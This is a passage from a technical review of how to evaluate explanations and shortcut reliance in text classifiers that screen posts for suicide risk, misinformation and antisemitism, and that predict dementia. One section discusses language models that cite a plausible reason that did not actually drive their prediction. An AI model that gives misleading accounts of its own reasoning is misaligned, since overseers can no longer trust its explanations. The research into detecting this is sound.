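| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 0.454 | 0.592 | 4.95 | 0.670 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 0.569 | 0.626 | 4.93 | 0.717 |

Claude's explanations left out more than half of the experts' phrases, yet GPT-4.1 gave them nearly perfect marks for coherence. A fluent explanation can therefore sound complete while missing what a professional noticed. Coherence makes up 30% of the combined rating and is almost the same for every model, so it mostly just adds about 0.3 to each total.

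Span recall measures agreement with the experts, which is plausibility, although Bolegave and Bhattacharya describe it as a measure of faithfulness. It also doesn't penalize quoting too much, so an explanation that repeated the entire post would score 1. They observe that explanations written without examples were often longer, which could be why GPT-4.1 had better recall in that setting.

CRADLE Bench, Byun and colleagues' dataset, records labels and timing but not the phrases that support them, so it can be used to check a system's conclusions but not its reasons. The timing is still valuable. The Cup puts a past attempt at the same level as a recent one, while Byun and colleagues separate current danger from past danger because the appropriate response often depends on it. They also label only what has happened to the writer, so a post about a friend's crisis doesn't count. This makes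 the task harder for a system that only looks for alarming words.

### One expert's reasons as the answer key

Even with professional annotators, a team has to decide what each label covers. Byun and colleagues had two people independently label each post for the first three of ten rounds, and discussing the disagreements led the team to change the set of labels. They added child abuse as a category after the first round, and in the third round they added the time tags and divided suicidal thoughts into passive and active. A post from the first round could therefore need a new label even if nobody had misread it.

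After the third round, one annotator labelled each post. Byun and colleagues later sent 131 of the 600 test posts to a board-certified psychologist because the original labels differed from the answers of GPT and Claude models. This is a sensible way to find slips, but it misses posts that the annotator and both models misread in the same way. Any corrections in the models' favour would also raise their measured accuracy, and GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest exact-match scores of the individual models, at about 82% each.

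Professional judgements can also differ from what people signal by where they post. Byun and colleagues took their posts from forums about suicide, self-harm and abuse, as well as broader ones about depression and loneliness. Their annotators found no crisis in 186 of the 600 test posts. The annotators were told to leave unclear cases unlabelled, so these posts did not clearly show any of the study's seven types of crisis, but their writers may still have been struggling. Someone on the forum might reasonably have thought that such a post needed an answer.

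Clinicians can disagree even more about the evidence for a label than about the label itself. Suppose two clinicians read "gave my dog to my sister. sorry for everything, I don't want to be here anymore". Both label it Ideation, but the first marks "gave my dog to my sister" as the evidence and the second marks "I don't want to be here anymore". A system that returns only the second phrase gets a phrase F1 of 0 against the first clinician, 1 against the second, and 0.67 against the two sets combined, even though its output is the same each time.

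If the answer key comes from one expert, another expert's reason counts as an error. Soft rationales, which record how many annotators marked each word, would avoid this. However, they could give a rare but important observation by the most experienced clinician the same low weight as a careless highlight. Short written justifications would help distinguish the two.

The Cup's organisers could estimate how much this matters without annotating everything again. They could ask two clinicians to mark the same 200 posts independently, without seeing the existing annotations, and calculate phrase F1 between them. They should report the result separately for posts with evidence, because the average over all posts gives full credit whenever both clinicians mark nothing. If the clinicians scored 0.70 against each other on those posts, a system that scored 0.80 against the original annotations would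 not necessarily have better clinical judgement than either of them, because it might have learned the three original annotators' habits in marking phrases.

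## Misinformation and disease prediction: written justifications and language models that give their own reasons

In a written justification, an expert can point out what is missing from a text as well as draw on outside knowledge. A clinician who reads "gave my dog to my sister" in a post might note that the writer gives no ordinary reason for it, such as moving house. The clinician can't highlight a missing reason, and no word in the post has an attribution that corresponds to it.

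Researchers use written justifications in three ways. They train a model to write a justification along with each label, include justifications in the model's input, or evaluate a model's reasons against an expert's justification. Justifications in the input usually appear in a few worked examples in the prompt, because new posts don't come with justifications. Evaluating a model's reasons against an expert's requires a judge, often another language model, because the same reason can be worded differently.

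### Training on reasons that people wrote

Self-rationalisation means training a model to output both a label and a justification for it. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested whether this makes models rely less on shortcuts. (A different Ross devised the gradient penalty tested on grey patches.) They trained six models from the BART, T5 and GPT-2 families, all very small by current standards, on natural language inference and on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. In one inference example, the first sentence describes a couple playing in the tide with their son, and the second describes the family sitting down for dinner. The human justification for the label "contradiction" is that the family can't do both at once.

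To find shortcuts, the researchers looked for words that appeared with one label more often than chance would explain, such as "sleeping" and "nobody" with the contradiction label. They then selected "hard" test examples in which one of these words appears with a different label. The table shows the percentage-point change in the larger BART model's accuracy from using justifications, after training on 1,000 examples.

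| Task | Justifications used in training | All test examples | Hard examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | The correct ones | +1.1 | +2.0 |
| Inference | Shuffled between examples | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| Questions | Why the right answer is right | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| Questions | Why the other answers are wrong | −4.1 | −3.7 |
| Questions | Both combined | −2.3 | −1.7 |

Shuffled justifications did not work as well as the correct ones, so the content of the justifications mattered, although the gains on hard examples are only about twice their standard errors. In Herrewijnen and colleagues' ordinary film-review experiments, by contrast, random words often did as well as human highlights.

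The effect also depended on the amount of training data. On the inference task, justifications made BART and GPT-2 more robust when training examples were few. With more examples, up to 100,000, every model except the larger BART got worse on some of the tests for shortcuts. Results for T5 and for the everyday questions were more mixed. Within a model family, the larger model usually benefited more or lost less. Changes in ordinary test accuracy didn't reliably predict changes in robustness.

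### When a language model writes the training reasons

Human justifications are expensive, so developers now often have a large language model write them. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, used GPT-3.5 to write justifications for 18 tasks and kept those that led to the correct answer. They then trained Llama 2 to write a justification before the answer. Compared with training on answers alone, accuracy rose by more than 40 points on each of four maths datasets but fell on 11 of the 18 tasks.

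They also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is right 60% of the time when its confidence is 90%, the error for those predictions is 0.30. Expected calibration error averages these gaps over ten bands of confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each. Training on answers alone made calibration worse, and justifications lessened this effect in 12 of the 18 tasks. But changes in calibration closely followed changes in accuracy, so justifications did little for calibration where accuracy fell most.

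To find out why accuracy fell, Zhu and colleagues replaced the justifications with meaningless placeholders of the same length. Accuracy returned to about the level of answer-only training. They conclude that the meaning of the justifications caused the harm, not the format or the extra computation. Placeholders also remove the risk that the model writes a bad justification and then follows it.

The errors suggest that this happened often. In a sample of 100 cases that only the answer-only model classified correctly, the other model's justification was illogical in 57 and missed the point in 18. For instance, one justification described a story about Sun Microsystems postponing a conference as being about a company's decisions, and the model labelled it "business" instead of "science/technology". Another 23 justifications restated the question. The answer failed to follow from the stated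 reasoning in only two cases.

### Dementia: good reasons, worse predictions

In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of training on predicting whether a person would receive a dementia diagnosis within five years. They turned health records into text that lists each person's sex, diagnoses and test results, with their age at each diagnosis or test. A language model that was given the correct answers wrote the training justifications.

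The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen models with seven to eight billion parameters. Training on labels alone gave an average AUC of 0.734 for ranking future patients above controls. Models trained to write a justification before predicting averaged 0.604, or 0.592 if the justification was in numbered steps.

These averages cover 504 configurations, which come from 72 trained models, each run with seven ways of generating output. Because the configurations reuse the same models and were all tested on the same 853 people, the published p-values overstate the certainty. The gap is still hard to dismiss, because the best model trained on labels alone scored 0.849 and the best one trained to give reasons first scored 0.698.

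A clinical expert rated a sample of the justifications to check whether poor quality explained the result. The average scores for logic, biomedical correctness, relevance to dementia and fidelity to the record ranged from 7.0 to 8.7, which Su and colleagues consider high. All the averages are whole numbers or sixths, such as 8.33 and 7.83, so the sample may have been very small.

As a second check, they gave untrained models five worked examples with justifications. AUC rose to 0.648, from 0.563 when the prompt only asked for reasoning. They take this as evidence that the justifications contain useful information. But they didn't test the same five examples without justifications, so the examples alone might have produced the gain.

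The best model that gave reasons first had 86 false positives and 112 false negatives, compared with 26 and 98 for the best label-only model. It often treated smoking, high body weight or abnormal blood fats as enough to predict dementia. These are sensible reasons to mention, but they don't separate the two groups well if many people who never develop dementia have them too. In other cases it predicted no dementia because the record contained no dementia code. That was a poor reason, because the researchers had cut off each patient's record at least a year before the first such diagnosis.

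The most informative test changed only the order of the training text. These are the AUC values:

| Training text | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Justification, then label | 0.738 | 0.676 |
| Label, then the same justification | 0.814 | 0.788 |

Su and colleagues' explanation is that the model that wrote the justifications had already been given the answer. One justification ends by stating that a dementia diagnosis within five years "is therefore supported", immediately before the label 1. A model trained on such text can learn to copy the label from that sentence without learning which records lead to dementia, which makes the justification itself a kind of shortcut. For a new patient, the trained model has to write the justification without being given the answer, and its prediction then follows whatever it has written.

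Putting the label first avoids this problem, but then the justification a doctor sees was written after the label and can't have influenced it. The models in Ross and colleagues' experiments also gave the label first. Training on justifications may still affect how such a model processes a record.

### Misinformation: which steps matter to the verdict

In a study of misinformation, *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026), training on labels alone gave the worst results. The researchers wanted small models that could judge whether a claim was real or fake and explain the verdict. Three larger Qwen models wrote justifications for 316,000 fact-checked claims, typically in more than ten steps, such as checking the source or comparing the claim with scientific knowledge. Each model had to reach its own verdict, and the researchers discarded justifications that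 reached the wrong verdict.

They measured how much each step contributed by removing it:

contribution = log P(verdict | claim, all steps) − log P(verdict | claim, all other steps)

P is the probability that a small model assigns to the verdict, given the claim and the steps. If P is 0.90 with every step and 0.93 without the step about the source, that step's contribution is −0.03. A step is unnecessary by this measure if its contribution is negative.

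On average, 42.85% of the steps in justifications for correct verdicts were unnecessary, and the figure for incorrect verdicts was almost the same, 41.55%. These figures don't show that nearly half of the steps were harmful, because most contributions were close to zero, and tiny fluctuations will make the contribution of a step with no real effect negative about half the time. The measure also concerns the small model that reads the justification, so it gives little evidence of why the larger model that wrote it reached its verdict.

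For sufficiency, Wang and colleagues ranked the steps by contribution and counted how many of the best ones were enough to support the verdict:

log P(verdict | claim, best steps) ≥ 0.99 × log P(verdict | claim, all steps)

Two steps were enough for about 2.8% of the justifications for correct verdicts, and four or fewer were enough for 12.9%. The researchers conclude that few justifications contain a small set of decisive steps, but the formula as printed is too strict. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so multiplying by 0.99 raises the required probability. If the full justification gives a probability of 0.900, the best steps must give about 0.901, so even the full justification would fail. The real share of justifications with a few decisive steps could be much higher.

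The LonsRex training method uses these measurements to choose which justifications to train on. It favours justifications whose steps raise the model's confidence on average, where few steps lower it and steps outside the best three also contribute. It also compares the justifications that different models wrote for the same claim, to find kinds of checks that contribute repeatedly. The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy after training on different data. The first row is the score for calling every claim real.

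| Training data | GossipCop++ | PolitiFact++ | MultiDis | EUDisinfo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; always "real" | 50.0% | 66.7% | 73.9% | 67.1% |
| 316,000 labels, no justifications | 50.5% | 40.5% | 77.3% | 65.1% |
| 598,000 justifications with correct verdicts | 63.9% | 77.6% | 84.1% | 77.7% |
| 202,000 of these, from one model | 64.8% | 83.4% | 87.2% | 79.9% |
| 200,000 chosen by LonsRex | 68.0% | 87.1% | 92.3% | 85.0% |

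LonsRex beat the best single source of justifications by about four points on average. It was not compared with 200,000 justifications drawn at random from all three models, so mixing sources could explain part of the gain.

The label-only model did worse than always answering "real" on two test sets, which suggests that it had learned patterns that failed on new sources. Its training claims came from several public collections, and it may have learned their style or common topics. The researchers didn't test for this, but it would help explain the difference from the dementia study, where the test and training records came from the same source, so any shortcut would still have worked. The justifications also differed, because Su and colleagues gave the correct answer to the model that wrote theirs.

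More reasoning did not always improve accuracy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote more steps than the Qwen models but called too many real claims fake, and its accuracy on PolitiFact++ was 57.1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model making so many checks is likely to find some reason for doubt, and then tends to answer "fake".

### Counting the times a model states a shortcut

Since a justification is in words, researchers can read it and check whether it openly relies on a shortcut. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, did this for models that judge whether an image effectively conveys a message. For "Make coffee at home", one model called an image persuasive because it showed a coffee machine, although people had found it unpersuasive. The shortcut is to treat the presence of something related to the message as sufficient. Their measure is:

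shortcut rate = positive predictions that state the shortcut as the main reason / all positive predictions

GPT-6 Astra was used to label which justifications stated the shortcut, and its labels agreed with human annotators' 90% of the time. A justification that mentions the coffee machine doesn't count as stating the shortcut if it also explains how the machine would affect the viewer.

Lee and colleagues then trained four small models on justifications from larger ones, including some that weighed evidence against persuasiveness. The table compares the models before and after this training, always with the justification first. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on persuasive and unpersuasive images, so guessing scores 50%. The last column is explained below.

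| Model | Shortcut rate | Balanced accuracy | Sensitivity to cited evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | 64.6% → 25.7% | 56.9% → 74.8% | 75.4% → 66.5% |
| Qwen | 20.5% → 12.6% | 61.9% → 75.1% | 82.1% → 70.0% |
| LLaVA | 13.9% → 11.4% | 52.0% → 72.5% | 79.5% → 57.2% |
| Gemma | 1.8% → 4.4% | 55.2% → 75.7% | 63.4% → 69.3% |

Before training, the shortcut almost never appeared in Gemma's stated reasons, yet its predictions were little better than guessing. It appeared in LLaVA's reasons for one in seven of its positive predictions, but LLaVA labeled 94% of the persuasive images persuasive, and only about half of its positive predictions were correct. The stated reasons seldom revealed why these models made so many positive predictions. A high shortcut rate is a useful warning, but a low one is weak evidence that a model doesn't use the shortcut, because a model could lower its rate just by learning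 to add a sentence about the viewer's feelings.

The researchers edited each image to weaken the cited evidence and test whether it affected the prediction. Sensitivity is the share of images for which this edit lowered the probability of the original prediction. Unrelated edits lowered that probability about half the time, so a sensitivity near 50% means that the cited evidence had no special effect.

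After training, more of the justifications described the image accurately (79.3% on average, up from 61.5%) and nearly all supported the model's own prediction. But sensitivity fell in three of the four models. Lee and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to cite more details, including some that mattered little to the prediction. People judged that about a quarter of the edits hadn't shifted persuasiveness as intended, so the scores are imprecise.

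Better justifications didn't help identify mistakes either. Between 74% and 81% of the trained models' wrong predictions came with a justification that fitted both the image and the prediction, about the same share as for correct predictions. Training on labels alone produced similar balanced accuracy, between 72% and 75%.

### Why a good reason may not be the real one

A language model could assign a high risk level because of a hashtag but cite the writer's despair as the reason, just as a system in the Cup could return a good phrase that played no part in its decision. The model was trained on many explanations of why such posts are worrying, so it can produce a good one whether or not that reason affected its answer.

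*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model generates explanations by the same process as its predictions, without information about how it made those predictions. If so, researchers have to check an explanation like any other output. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) says that a model's written reasoning doesn't always cause its prediction, citing as evidence a finding by Turpin and colleagues that features added to a prompt can bias the model's reasoning.

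However, stated reasons do contain information about a model's behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help a second model predict what the first will do. The explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and, for the best models, corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. An average gain of this size still leaves many cases where the explanation didn't help, and a rare shortcut could be among them.

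Some 2026 studies test directly whether large models rely on surface cues. In *BAIT* (2026), six models marked the passages in news articles that could trigger a reader's cognitive biases. For the three biases with the most obvious cues, only 9.2% of the marked passages matched the annotators', compared with 26.9% for the other six biases. Many of the passages that didn't match contained the cue without the bias. For example, all six models marked a sentence attributing a fact to a public health agency as an appeal to authority. Of the passages that models marked for negativity but no annotator marked for any bias, 59% contained a negative word, compared with 20% of random text.

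This is good evidence that the models respond to surface cues, although the comparison shows only a correlation. Replacing the agency's name with that of a less authoritative source and rerunning the models would test the cue's effect directly.

*All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026) reports a more reassuring result for financial misinformation. A simple classifier that used only length, punctuation, numbers and word overlap did much worse than the median language model, and the paper concludes that such cues don't explain the models' success. The cues can't explain all of that success, but a language model could still use them alongside better evidence, as BERT used both words and punctuation in the planted-cue experiment.

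## What to measure besides accuracy when a classifier monitors people's posts

Suppose an online forum has 100,000 posts, and 1,000 of them show a risk of suicide. A classifier that flags nothing is right about the other 99,000, so its accuracy is 99%.

A classifier that finds 600 of the risk posts and wrongly flags 1,980 others has an accuracy of 97.62%, lower than that of the program that does nothing. Its recall, the share of risk posts it finds, is 60%. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that are risk posts, is 600 out of 2,580, or about 23%.

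Precision depends heavily on how rare the risk posts are. This classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless posts, so on a test set with 1,000 risk posts and 1,000 harmless ones, it would raise only 20 false alarms and its precision would be 97%. Research datasets are often closer to this even mix than to a whole forum. In the 2026 Cup, for example, 63% of the labelled posts were above the lowest risk level, so high precision on that data wouldn't carry over to a whole forum.

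### Two classifiers with equal scores

Recall and precision can still hide a large difference between a classifier's performance on explicit posts and on implicit ones. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 risk posts mention suicide explicitly and 400 only imply it, like the post about giving a dog to a sister.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit posts found | 600 of 600 | 360 of 600 |
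| Implicit posts found | 0 of 400 | 240 of 400 |
| False alarms | 1,980 | 1,980 |
| Accuracy | 97.62% | 97.62% |
| Recall | 60% | 60% |
| Precision | 23% | 23% |

Classifiers A and B differ only in the first two rows. A finds the people a good keyword list would find. If the forum already has such a list, A adds nothing, while B finds 240 people whom nobody would otherwise have noticed. Without a keyword list, B would be hard to justify, because it misses 240 people who say outright that they are thinking about suicide.

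### How much each mistake matters

Accuracy gives equal weight to a missed risk post and a false alarm. Compared with flagging nothing, either classifier finds 600 more risk posts but raises 1,980 false alarms. Using either one is therefore better than flagging nothing if missing one risk post is worse than 3.3 false alarms. That is easy to accept when a false alarm takes a moderator two minutes to read, but much less obvious when it leads to the police going to someone's home.

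The choice of metric can reflect these priorities. *Transfer Learning for Risk Classification of Social Media Posts* (Howard, Maslej and colleagues, 2020) used 1,588 labelled posts from ReachOut, an Australian support forum for young people. About 59% of the posts needed no response from a moderator, and only 5.2% had the most urgent label, "crisis". The organisers of the dataset's original competition scored systems by macro F1 over the three labels that call for a response. A system that always answered "no response needed" would be about 59% accurate but have a macro F1 of zero.

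The best system scored 0.572. The error analysis was probably more useful to a moderator than the score, because it showed that the system often missed expressions of hopelessness.

When labels have an order, the size of a mistake matters too, and the model with the higher F1 can make worse mistakes. Riabi, Mouilleron and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Dataset Creation*, built COUNTER, a dataset of radical posts in English, French and Arabic with five levels for how strongly a post calls for action. They trained a classification model to treat the levels as separate categories and a regression model to predict a number, which they rounded. On the English posts, the classification model had the higher macro F1, 64.6 against 56.2. But the regression model ranked posts slightly better, and its mistakes were mostly between neighbouring levels, while the classification model sometimes confused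 distant ones.

### Toxicity scores for posts about antisemitism

In *How toxic is antisemitism?*, Mihaljević and Steffen (2023) found that Perspective API's recall differed by type of post. Many websites and researchers used this service, from Google and its sister company Jigsaw, to score how toxic a text is. Mihaljević and Steffen tested it on 3,642 German posts from Telegram and Twitter, written during the COVID-19 pandemic. About a fifth of the posts expressed or discussed antisemitism.

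At a threshold of 0.5, the service would have missed about a third of the explicitly antisemitic posts and more than half of those that used coded language, such as stories about a secret financial elite. Posts that criticised antisemitism scored higher than posts that endorsed it on nearly every attribute. For example, a sentence about the Holocaust's unique contempt for humanity scored 0.79 for toxicity, while a flat denial that the Holocaust happened scored 0.13.

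Most of the critical posts were tweets that the researchers had found by searching for keywords, while nearly all the antisemitism-related Telegram posts endorsed antisemitism. Some of the difference in scores between critical and antisemitic posts could therefore come from the platform or the search.

Their editing tests don't have this problem, because they compare each post with a changed version of itself. Adding the hashtag "#Juden" ("#Jews") to 679 posts about antisemitism raised the share with a toxicity score above 0.5 from 49% to 68%. In 89 explicitly antisemitic posts, replacing words for Jews with "globalist" lowered the number scoring above 0.5 from 69 to 49. The service was reacting to the name of a group, much like the hate speech classifiers with the identity-term shortcut.

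As a result, moderators risk removing posts that argue against antisemitism, while people who spread it can avoid detection by changing a word. Mihaljević and Steffen cite research showing that far-right extremists had already adopted code words to do this. Recall measured on last year's posts may therefore be higher than recall on this year's, even on the same platform.

### From internal tests to unseen posts

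A classifier can also do worse on new posts from the same forums. R, Ahmed and O'Connor (2026), in *AI as the Interpreter for Identifying Root Causes and Emotional Themes*, sorted Reddit posts about mental health by the main cause of the writer's distress: drugs and alcohol, early life, personality, or trauma and stress. They used 800 labelled posts to train Google's AutoML, which builds a classifier automatically, and PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023.

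AutoML had an F1 of 0.86 on its internal test, but matched the majority label of three human raters on only 34 of 50 unseen posts (68%). PaLM 2 had an F1 of 0.79 on its validation data and matched 40 of the 50 (80%). Someone who chose by internal results would have picked AutoML. The difference on the unseen posts was not statistically significant (P = .24), so the study doesn't establish that PaLM 2 was better.

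The mix of categories doesn't explain AutoML's fall. If it had kept its internal recall for each category, it would have got about 43 of the 50 right. Most of the loss was in personality, where recall fell from 88% to 53%, and in trauma and stress, where it fell from 80% to 61%.

How the researchers chose the 800 posts may have contributed, because they used keywords to find candidates for each category and left out posts with several competing causes. These choices make keywords unusually reliable in the training data and in any test drawn from it. The human raters' job was also harder than it looks from the labels. For one post about exhaustion after a pregnancy, two raters chose trauma and stress, and the third chose personality.

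R and colleagues think AutoML relied more on keywords than PaLM 2 did. AutoML labelled a suicidal student's post about exams as "early life", perhaps because of the words "freshman" and "school". But the researchers based this view on their interpretation of a few selected posts. They didn't compute attributions, and they limited PaLM 2's output to a label, so neither system's output included an explanation. They could have run a simple test by deleting "freshman" and running AutoML again.

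All 50 posts came from the same collection as the training data. Classifiers can rank differently on posts from another source. Howard and colleagues trained classifiers on posts from the ReachOut forum and tested them on 179 Reddit posts that experts had labelled for suicide risk. With one training tool, a classifier that used Google's Universal Sentence Encoder came second on the forum posts, with 0.479, but scored 0.236 on Reddit, below the 0.25 expected from shuffled labels. One that used only a simple sentiment dictionary came last on the forum posts, with 0.263, but scored 0.353 on Reddit. The two datasets define risk differently, so the drop is hard to interpret, but the reversed order is a reason not to choose a classifier by its in-domain score.

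### Errors that fall on particular groups

Riabi and colleagues wanted to check whether their classifier made different errors for different people, but they seldom knew who had written a post. So they asked a language model to write posts as invented people with a stated age, religion, ethnicity and other traits. Annotators labelled these posts, and the researchers compared the classifier's errors across groups.

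The main measure was the equalized odds difference. Here it is the larger of two gaps between the best-treated and worst-treated groups: one in how often the classifier correctly passes harmless posts, and one in how often it wrongly passes posts that call for action. The difference was 0.68 for ethnicity in English and 0.05 for gender. A classifier that passed 90% of one group's harmless posts and 22% of another's would have a difference of at least 0.68.

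These numbers are useful for deciding where to look, but they don't estimate how the classifier would treat real people. The annotators noticed that the invented posts sometimes depended on stereotypical words, so the gaps may come from those words or from some groups' posts being harder to classify. The measure also compares the two most extreme groups, so the gap tends to be wider when there are many groups, and the gender data had only two. A cleaner test would change one phrase in an otherwise identical post, as in the antisemitism experiments.

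Riabi and colleagues warn that using such models to profile or prosecute individuals would be a gross misuse. Group errors of this size would make such misuse worse.

### Well calibrated and wrong

A monitoring team may want to measure calibration, which shows how far to trust the classifier's probabilities. But a classifier can be well calibrated on the test data because it relies on a shortcut that works there.

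The hashtag classifier from the start of this reference is an example. On its first platform, a post with the hashtag has a 94.7% chance of being a risk post (900 of 950), and a post without it has a 90.5% chance of being harmless (950 of 1,050). If the classifier outputs exactly these probabilities, its expected calibration error there is zero.

On the second platform, where 30% of posts in both classes have the hashtag, the classifier is still about 92% confident on average but is right only half the time:

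calibration error = 0.3 × (0.947 − 0.5) + 0.7 × (0.905 − 0.5) = 0.42

Nothing about the classifier has changed. Its errors are confident because the hashtag used to be such good evidence.

Bihani and Rayz (2025), in *The Reliability Paradox*, looked for this pattern in five language models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on eight datasets. They counted a prediction as "shortcut-cued" if the words that an attribution method ranked as most important were also among the 5% of words most strongly associated with the predicted label. The table gives the range across the five models.

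| Dataset | Shortcut-cued predictions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| News topics | 92% to 97% | 0.01 |
| Hate speech | 92% to 95% | 0.36 to 0.48 |

The models relied on strongly associated words about equally often in both tasks. Those words led to correct answers much more often for news, which kept the calibration error low in that task. The hate speech results support the claim that calibration error is a poor indicator of shortcut use, but they don't fit Bihani and Rayz's stronger conclusion that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts.

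The count of words strongly associated with a label also includes words that are good reasons for that label. "Awesome," for example, is associated with positive reviews because it is a reason to call a review positive. Expert rationales could improve the measure by limiting it to associated words that no expert marked.

Calibration doesn't distinguish classifiers A and B either. Both flag 2,580 posts, of which 23.3% are risk posts, and leave 97,420 unflagged, of which 0.41% are risk posts. If each classifier assigns a 23.3% probability of risk to every flagged post and 0.41% to every unflagged post, both are perfectly calibrated, even though A misses every implicit post.

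### What each measure can reveal

No single number covers all of these problems, so a team would need several measures.

| Measure | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Recall by type of post and by group | Misses concentrated in implicit posts, coded language or one group | The cause of the misses, or types that nobody thought to label |
| Out-of-domain test | Failure on a new source | The cue responsible, or results on a third source |
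| Flipped test, where a suspected cue points to the wrong label | Dependence on that cue | Cues that nobody suspected |
| Agreement with expert reasons | Suspicious words, and evidence that a reviewer would not recognise | Whether the evidence affected the decision |
| Faithfulness, measured by deleting the evidence | Whether the decision depends on it | Whether it is a good reason |
| Calibration | Whether probabilities match outcomes on similar posts | Shortcuts that still work on those posts |
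| Reviewers' workload | Hours of reading for each risk post found | Risk posts that never reach a reviewer |

Recall for each type of post would have distinguished classifier A from classifier B, but it is hard to measure. The missed posts are among the 97,420 that the classifier didn't flag, and a random sample of 1,000 of those would contain only about four missed posts. A team could instead ask clinicians to collect implicit posts from old threads. With 100 such posts, a measured recall of 60% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. That is precise enough to reveal classifier A's weakness, though the collection wouldn't show how common implicit posts are.

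Expert rationales help sort posts into explicit and implicit ones. A post is explicit if an expert highlighted a mention of suicide or self-harm, and implicit if all the highlighted reasons are of other kinds. This doesn't require training the classifier on the highlights or comparing them with its attributions.

Workload is easier to measure. At two minutes a post, reviewers need 86 hours to read the 2,580 flagged posts, and they read 4.3 posts for each risk post they find. If they had only 40 hours, they could read fewer than half of the flagged posts, so real recall would depend on the order in which the posts appear.

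### Objections to scoring explanations

Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022), in *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, propose that benchmarks score explanations as well as labels. They argue that explaining a decision is harder than making it, so a system that explains well must also classify well.

The proposal starts from the observation that developers optimise whatever a benchmark scores, but that is also a reason to doubt it. SRA's attention and the phrases from several Cup systems agreed well with the annotators' choices without showing what decided the label, so a benchmark that scores agreement with experts would rate both highly. Adding a faithfulness score would help, but Schlegel and colleagues note that sufficiency and comprehensiveness, two such measures, can keep fluctuating after a model's accuracy has settled.

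Another problem is the time annotators need to justify their labels. Schlegel and colleagues expect a justification to add little mental effort, since annotators already need a reason to choose a label. They cite Zaidan and colleagues for this, but most of the annotators in that study took about twice as long when they also gave justifications.

Experts disagree about labels as well as the reasons for them. Two linguists relabelled COUNTER's French posts under deliberately loose instructions. A model trained on the original contractor's labels had a macro F1 of 65.7 against those labels, but only 52.6 against the majority vote of the three sets. On the English posts, agreement about calls for action had a kappa of 0.13. Since changing the reference labels can move a score by 13 points, a two-point gain in agreement with one expert's highlights means very little.

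The most serious objection is that behavioural tests may make rationales unnecessary. Mihaljević and Steffen exposed a keyword bias by adding and replacing words, without using rationales or attributions. Their result is more convincing than an overlap score because changing the word changed the classifier's output. An editing test is usually the better way to check a suspected cue.

But someone has to suspect a cue before they can test for it. The researchers knew that "globalist" is an antisemitic code, but many annotators wouldn't. In public data used to train such toxicity models, 54 crowd workers rated a comment full of antisemitic codes at an average toxicity of only 0.33. Experts' rationales can suggest what to test, including words that should change the prediction but don't. A few hundred annotated posts may be enough for this.

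### What police users wanted from explanations

A faithful explanation can still be of no help to the person reading it. Herrewijnen, Loerakker and colleagues (2024), in *Requirements and Attitudes towards Explainable AI in Law Enforcement*, studied police employees in the Netherlands who used a text classifier. For these users, the usability and usefulness of an explanation mattered a great deal, while interpretability and understandability mattered less. They seem to have wanted help with their work more than an account of the model. (The Netherlands Police was among the funders of the study.)

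Officers' attitudes to AI may differ elsewhere. *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* (2025) describes the Dutch officers as positive about AI and contrasts them with officers in another study, who had mixed views.

The Dutch police have publicly described one such classifier, though it may not be the one in the study. According to the Algorithm Register's entry *Text classification for undermining themes* (2026), it has sorted police records by topic since December 2023, because keyword searches did not always find the right ones. It shows an explanation with each result, and officers can turn off its suggestions. For ethical reasons, the police also keep a list of words that the model may not use, but it can still use other words that often accompany them.

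The police retrain the model regularly on officers' assessments. If officers mostly read the records that the model ranks highly, they will rarely correct its misses, and retraining may preserve those errors. Giving officers a few low-ranked records chosen at random would reduce this risk and let the police estimate recall.

Usefulness also needs its own test, because users can like an explanation that misleads them. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), an experiment on predictive policing with retired officers and lay users, explanations that combined text and visuals were associated with higher stated trust. *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (2025) sets a better goal than trust: officers should neither stubbornly reject the system's recommendations nor complacently accept them. *Fundamental considerations for the use of explainable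 AI in law enforcement* (Europol's Zocholl, Stampouli and colleagues, 2025) adds that no known method guarantees an explanation that fully reflects how a model works. Users therefore need to be able to notice when an explanation is wrong.

A forum could test this by giving reviewers flagged posts with and without explanations and recording their time and mistakes. Suppose explanations cut the reading time from 2 minutes per post to 1.5, so that the 2,580 flagged posts take 64.5 hours to review instead of 86. If reviewers also dismiss 5% of the real risk posts because the highlighted words look harmless, the forum misses 30 people whom the classifier had found.
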